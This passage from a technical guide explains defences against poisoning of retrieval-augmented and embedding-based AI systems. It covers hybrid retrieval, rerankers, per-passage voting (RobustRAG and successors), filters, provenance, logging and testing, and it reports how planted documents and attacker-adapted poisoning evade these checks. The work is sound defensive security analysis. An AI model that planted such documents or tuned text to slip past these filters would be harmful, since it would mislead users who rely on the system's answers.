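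Larger models are sometimes harder to fool, but not always. In the HotFlip test described earlier, the largest Qwen3 embedding model was harder to fool than the smallest. Tamber and colleagues compared reward models with one, three and eight billion parameters, none of which had adversarial training as far as they knew. The three-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and inserting an unrelated sentence worked more often as the models got larger. Reward models aren't embedding models, but the result is a reason to test a larger embedding model under attack before paying for it as a defence.

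## Building systems that tolerate a fooled embedding

Attackers will sometimes fool even a hardened embedding model, so the rest of the system has to limit what they gain. A useful rule is that systems may use similarity scores to select candidates, but should not rely on them alone to grant trust, permission or safety clearance. A high score is evidence that two texts are similar, but not that either text is true or that its author is honest. An agent can use similarity to pick ten tools out of several hundred, but a separate list should determine which of them it may run for the current user. In a safety filter, a prompt with no match should go on to the next check rather than be cleared as safe.

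Operators chose embeddings for their speed, and every added check slows the system down. How much this matters depends on how long the rest of the work takes. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which presents a poisoning attack and tests defences against it, reports that a reranker adds 100 to 200 milliseconds per query. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, timed an ordinary RAG system at 0.44 seconds for a short answer and 7.69 seconds for a biography. At those speeds, a 150-millisecond check would add about a third to the time for the short answer and 2 percent to the time for the biography.

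The objection is stronger for caches. A cache operator must either use a much faster check, such as the deletion test described earlier, or run slow checks only on questions where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

### Adding word matching to vector search

Hybrid retrieval scores each document twice, once by embedding similarity and once by the words it shares with the query, usually with BM25. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, combined the two as

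score = α v + (1 − α) b

where v is the vector score and b the BM25 score, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for the query, and α is the weight on the vector. Suppose α is 0.5 and a planted passage of odd words has v = 1 but b = 0.1. Its total is 0.55. A genuine passage with v = 0.8 and b = 0.7 scores 0.75 and ranks above it.

Thornton tried 50 attacks on a collection of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security. Each attack planted two documents, one mostly harmless and one with harmful instructions, and used gradients to choose words that raised their embedding similarity. With vectors alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 of the 50 attacks. With hybrid retrieval, this never happened at any of the three weights tested. Adding keywords to the documents didn't help the attacker in any of the 25 configurations tried.

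An attack that failed 50 times in a row could still have a true success rate of 5.8 percent, since the chance of that many failures would be 0.942⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. The result also didn't carry over to a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, where both planted documents reached the top five in all 25 attacks, with or without word matching. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for nearly all harmless queries, which would make them easy to notice, but they would still reach the language model until someone noticed them.

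An attacker who knows about the word matching can target both scores together. In 25 such attacks on a sample of the security collection, both documents reached the top five every time, at all three weights. Thornton says hybrid retrieval raises the bar significantly, citing a change in success from 38 percent on vectors alone to between 20 and 44 percent for the joint attack, but these figures use different definitions of success. The 38 percent counts every attack that got both documents retrieved, while the 20 to 44 percent counts only attacks whose documents also stayed out of most harmless searches. By that stricter standard, only 6 percent of the original attacks succeeded on vectors alone.

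By both measures, the joint attack did better against hybrid retrieval than the original attack did against plain vectors. But the joint attack was tested on a sample of only 2,000 documents, which made it easier, so the comparison doesn't show how much protection hybrid retrieval would still give in a full collection.

Hybrid retrieval is a sensible default against text that exploits only the embedding. It probably does little against a fluent false answer, which tends to use the question's words. It may help more with documents that someone has tried to hide. The hiding attack described earlier added a short string and left the original text in place, so the document's BM25 score should barely change, though this prediction from how BM25 works still needs testing. Thornton didn't measure how adding word matching affects ordinary search quality.

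### Reranking the results

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues described earlier, rerankers roughly halved PoisonedRAG's success rate and nearly stopped crude planted instructions from working. Against plain disinformation, they reduced the attack's success rate only from 37 percent to between 28 and 30 percent. On a clean collection, they raised the share of correct answers from 33 percent to between 37 and 41 percent, so an operator benefits from a reranker even if nobody attacks.

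Reranking and hybrid retrieval are less effective against more carefully designed attacks. In *SilentRetrieval*, a reranker lowered the share of queries with planted text in the top ten from 84.6 to 73.2 percent. Larger rerankers lowered it to about 68 percent but took longer. Combining a reranker with hybrid retrieval lowered it to 67.3 percent, but the attack still controlled 41.5 percent of the answers.

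Splitting documents into passages before indexing can also weaken an attack. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a query's similarity to a whole planted document with its similarity to the most similar passage after splitting. At the smallest passage size they report, that passage typically kept only about a third of the original similarity for three older attacks. An attack they built to survive splitting and reranking kept 81 percent.

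This protection also depends on the planted document being long enough to split. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) found that the texts PoisonedRAG inserts for Natural Questions have a median length of 36 words. Many applications would store a text that short in one piece.

### Answering from each passage separately

In an ordinary RAG system, a single planted text can affect how the model treats the other passages. Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG to prevent this. The language model answers the question from each passage separately, and the software combines the answers, using a vote for multiple-choice questions.

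Suppose the search returns ten passages and two of them are planted. The planted passages have pushed out the two lowest-ranked genuine ones, so eight genuine votes remain. The attacker does best by giving both planted votes to the runner-up, B.

| Honest votes for A | Honest votes for B | Honest votes for others, or abstentions | Result after two planted votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | A wins, 5 to 4 |
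| 4 | 2 | 2 | Tie, 4 to 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | B wins, 5 to 4 |

If n_A and n_B are the honest votes for the winner and the runner-up, and at most k′ of the retrieved passages are planted, the system is certain to return A whenever

n_A − n_B > k′

This holds whatever the planted passages contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows the whole design. A fooled embedding model can affect which passages get a vote, but each planted passage still gets only one.

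The guarantee fails if the lead is k′ or less, or if the attacker gets more than k′ passages retrieved. If the attacker can edit genuine passages, the lead among the ten original votes must exceed 2k′, because one edit can take a vote from A and give it to B. The guarantee covers only which answer wins, so the system will still return the wrong answer if most honest passages are wrong or out of date.

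Voting doesn't work directly on free-text answers, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, discards the rare ones, and has the model write a final answer from the rest without seeing any passages. To certify a test question, the software tries every set of keywords that k′ planted passages could cause it to keep and checks that all the resulting answers are correct.

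RobustRAG, by Xiang and colleagues, could guarantee correct answers to 69 to 71 percent of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 percent of short-answer questions on two open models when one of ten passages was planted. When five of the ten were planted, it could guarantee none. In trials of real attacks, the attacker's answer appeared at most 15 percent of the time. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG and lost some quality on longer texts. The average rating of biographies generated by Llama 2 fell from 71.8 to 62.2 out of 100 with the keyword method, but only to 70.6 with a version that combines the model's predictions word by word.

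Voting among retrieved passages works only if few of them are planted. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker's five texts filled almost all of the five places in the results, and no vote can correct that. An operator can make the assumption more realistic by letting each author or website supply only one of the ten retrieved passages, so an attacker needs two sources to get two votes.

### Two successors and their guarantees

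*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate answers but uses them only to choose documents. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. The language model writes its final answer from the full passages in that set instead of from keywords.

With a perfect contradiction checker, this keeps exactly the honest documents as long as fewer than half are planted. For an imperfect checker, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of a planted document surviving shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are planted and the checker's error rates are low enough. With m honest documents, the probability that the checker wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers must be below 1/(2m), which is about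 6 percent for eight honest documents and 0.6 percent for 80. The condition therefore gets harder to meet as the number of documents grows, even though the guarantee is supposed to be strong when there are many documents. The checker they used was about 91 percent accurate on an ordinary test and 70 percent on a deliberately difficult one.

When two sets are equally large, ReliabilityRAG prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. Shen and colleagues designed it for web search, where engines have spent decades making top positions hard to manipulate. In a plain embedding search, the planted document may rank first because it fooled the embedding model, so this preference could favour the attacker. A version of the method accepts separate reliability scores, and it would be safer if those scores came from something other than similarity.

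Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid generating a separate answer for each passage. Their method forms every possible group of n passages from the K retrieved, embeds the groups, and picks one at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of them. The idea is that a few planted passages can't affect most of the groups. This requires clean groups to be in the majority:

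C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

where ε is the number of planted passages. With the eight passages and groups of three used in the main tests, there are 56 groups. One planted passage leaves 35 of them clean, but two leave only 20, which is less than half. The guarantee therefore covers one planted passage at these settings.

The guarantee also covers only vectors, not answers. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, the certified limit on how far an attack could move the result averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Two texts that far apart can be about different things. The experimental results are better than the certificate suggests. In that test, the defense cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 46 to 1 percent, compared with 9 percent under RobustRAG. RobustRAG gave slightly more correct answers (66 against 62 percent).

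Tan and colleagues measured about 6 seconds per response for PRA-RAG and 27 for RobustRAG. RobustRAG answered short questions in under two seconds in its designers' test. Different hardware, and whether the separate calls run in parallel, could explain much of the gap between the two RobustRAG figures, so an operator should measure the delay on the system that will run the defence.

### Filtering the retrieved text

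FilterRAG, from Edemacu and colleagues, tries to remove planted passages before the main language model reads them. A smaller language model first answers the question from each passage. The filter then counts how often words from the question and that answer, or words close to them in meaning, occur in the passage:

density = occurrences of those words / number of different words in the passage

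If a passage has 30 different words and the matching ones occur nine times in total, its density is 0.3. The default rule discards passages with a density of 0.2 or above.

On MS MARCO with GPT-4, the filter lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 82 to 9 percent, and 84 percent of answers were correct, almost as many as without an attack. These results depend heavily on the filter's cut-off. At 0.1, the attack succeeded 5 percent of the time, but only 62 percent of answers were correct because the filter also removed genuine passages. At 0.5, the attack succeeded 54 percent of the time. Edemacu and colleagues tested the filter only against PoisonedRAG, always with equal numbers of planted and clean passages, and didn't measure how much computation it needs.

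Such results may depend on a quirk of the test material, because PoisonedRAG's software puts the target question, word for word, at the start of each planted text. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that at least eight used texts containing the question. Another five used texts that stood out for their length or repetition. Twelve evaluations, including FilterRAG's, gave no proper false-alarm rate for the threshold used.

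They then deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's own texts and changed nothing else. The search still retrieved 93 percent of the texts for their target questions. The table shows how five defences performed, including their own versions of three published filters (RAGuard, TrustRAG and RAGDefender) and of ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check.

| Defence | What it looks for | Planted texts missed, with the question (%) | Missed, without the question (%) | Clean texts removed, without the question (%) | Added time per query |
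|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Improbable wording | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 503 ms |
| RAGuard | Uneven wording within a passage, odd similarity to the query | 19 | 76 | 6 | 487 ms |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Clusters of very similar passages | 0 | 7 | 15 | 125 ms |
| RAGDefender | Clusters and shared terms | 5 | 17 | 12 | 19 ms |
| Contradiction check | Answers that conflict | 94 | 87 | 39 | 7,258 ms |

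The times are for an ordinary desktop processor. In this test, half or more of the retrieved texts could be planted, while ReliabilityRAG's proof allows at most a fifth. That probably explains why the contradiction check did poorly, since planted texts that agree with one another can form the largest consistent set. FilterRAG wasn't in the test, but it counts the question's words, so deleting the question should weaken it too.

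A filter can also rank texts well but miss most of the planted ones. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own filter on planted medical texts padded to an ordinary length. It ranked planted texts above clean ones 95 percent of the time, but at its chosen threshold it missed 99 percent of the planted texts. Resetting the threshold to allow 5 percent false alarms reduced the misses to 32 percent. An attacker who could see the filter's decisions got 98 percent of planted texts through. The study is small, with 40 test questions per collection and one embedding model.

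Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested adapted versions of RobustRAG and TrustRAG and counted both the harm each defence prevented and the harm it caused. With one planted passage per question, TrustRAG appeared to remove the attacker's answer from 20 of 100 HotpotQA responses and introduce it into 20 others. After reading these 40 cases, they found that 16 removals and only six introductions were real, because many of the new responses mentioned the false answer to reject it. The net benefit was therefore 10 questions in 100.

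The scoring method changed which defence looked better. On Natural Questions, the attacker's answer appeared in 42 responses with RobustRAG and 46 with TrustRAG, but a language model used as a judge classified 20 of RobustRAG's responses as endorsing it and only seven of TrustRAG's. However, TrustRAG's responses to ordinary questions were often too vague for the judge to assess their correctness, so how much it harms answers for users is still unknown.

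Two simpler defences did badly. Detectors that look for unusual gaps in the similarity scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA when the attacker planted one passage, but none of 96 when the attacker planted five. With an instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence, Llama 3 8B endorsed the attacker's answer in 61 percent of cases, up from 35 percent without it. Similar instructions helped GPT-5.2 greatly in the tests described earlier, so an operator can't assume a prompt that protects one model will protect another.

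### Controlling sources and cleaning up

Experiments support the defences described so far. Controls on who can write, who can read and how staff remove bad text are based mainly on long-standing security practice, and few researchers have measured their effect on these attacks.

Provenance means a record of each passage's origin, including its author, date and route into the collection. With that record, the operator can set rules that a similarity score can't override. The medicines charity in the earlier example could let public notes answer questions about living with a condition but take all dosage information from the pharmacists' leaflets. The OWASP GenAI Security Project recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources and auditing the collection regularly. It also advises using software that detects hidden text when extracting a document's contents.

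Experiments can easily exaggerate how well source labels identify planted texts. In Kumar and Sahaym's data, the source label alone separated planted from clean texts perfectly, so they draw no conclusion about detection from it. A real attacker might take over a trusted account or edit a page with a good reputation.

Restricting write permissions reduces the number of people who can attempt an attack. An operator can hold text from new accounts for review, limit how much one account can add, and keep an assistant from saving its own answers as if they were approved documents. These controls can't stop an authorised user from making a mistake.

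To separate tenants (customers or departments that share a system), the database should apply each user's read permissions before ranking results, and take the user's identity from the login, never from the query. This control helped in Eric's two-company demonstration, but unapproved text in the company's own collection still got through. Caches should be separated in the same way, although this reduces cache hits, as described earlier.

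Logs help investigators find out what a bad document did. OWASP recommends detailed retrieval records that nobody can alter later. For an investigation, each record needs the query, the passages returned, their sources and the versions of the model and index. Logs can also be used to detect attacks. Thornton tested a monitor that flags documents retrieved mostly for sensitive queries. At a setting that would produce about seven alerts a day on the security collection, it caught only 17 percent of planted documents. On Wikipedia articles, it caught 67 percent with about ten alerts a day.

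After withdrawing a bad document, staff have to remove its passages and vectors, rebuild the index if deletion doesn't take effect at once, and clear any cached answers, summaries or agent notes that drew on it. This is much easier if every stored answer lists the passages used to produce it. Without such a list, tracing methods may help, and *ProGRank* (2026) mentions research systems that trace an attack back to the texts that caused it. After the cleanup, staff should repeat the affected questions to confirm that the withdrawn content is gone.

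### Testing before and after deployment

A test should use the whole system, with its real thresholds, passage lengths and language model. To test for false matches, testers can plant marked documents in a private copy of the system, including both fluent false answers and text built to exploit the embedding. Kumar and Sahaym count an attack as successful only if the search retrieves the altered text, its message is intact and it passes the filter. This excludes text that evades a filter but never reaches a user.

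To test for missed matches, testers can reword prohibited requests and edit pages that carry important warnings, then check whether the system still finds them. A person should confirm that each new version deserves the same decision as the original. In both kinds of test, the testers should know the defences. The report should give the average result, the result for the worst category of attack, and the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use.

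Dahal and Xiong's software runs every question four times, with and without the attack and with and without the defence, so a tester can see what the defence breaks as well as what it stops. An attack must fail about 300 independent times in a row before a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that it works less than 1 percent of the time, and that result applies only to attacks like the ones tried.

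The operator should repeat the tests after any change to the embedding model, the reranker, the language model or the way documents are split. The drift study showed that a classifier built on the old embeddings can fail after the embedding model changes, while its confidence scores stay high. Keeping the old index until the new one has passed lets the operator switch back quickly.

Finally, the operator has to decide what happens when a check fails, times out or gives an unclear result. A cache can treat the question as new and generate a fresh answer. A filter can send the prompt to a model that reads the full text, and an agent can ask the user before it acts. Refusing to answer is often the easiest choice for a RAG system, but an attacker can cause refusals with a blocker document. The medicines charity would do better to look up the pharmacists' leaflet by the name of the medicine, instead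 of by similarity, and show the leaflet itself. Testers should switch off each check in turn to make sure the fallback runs.
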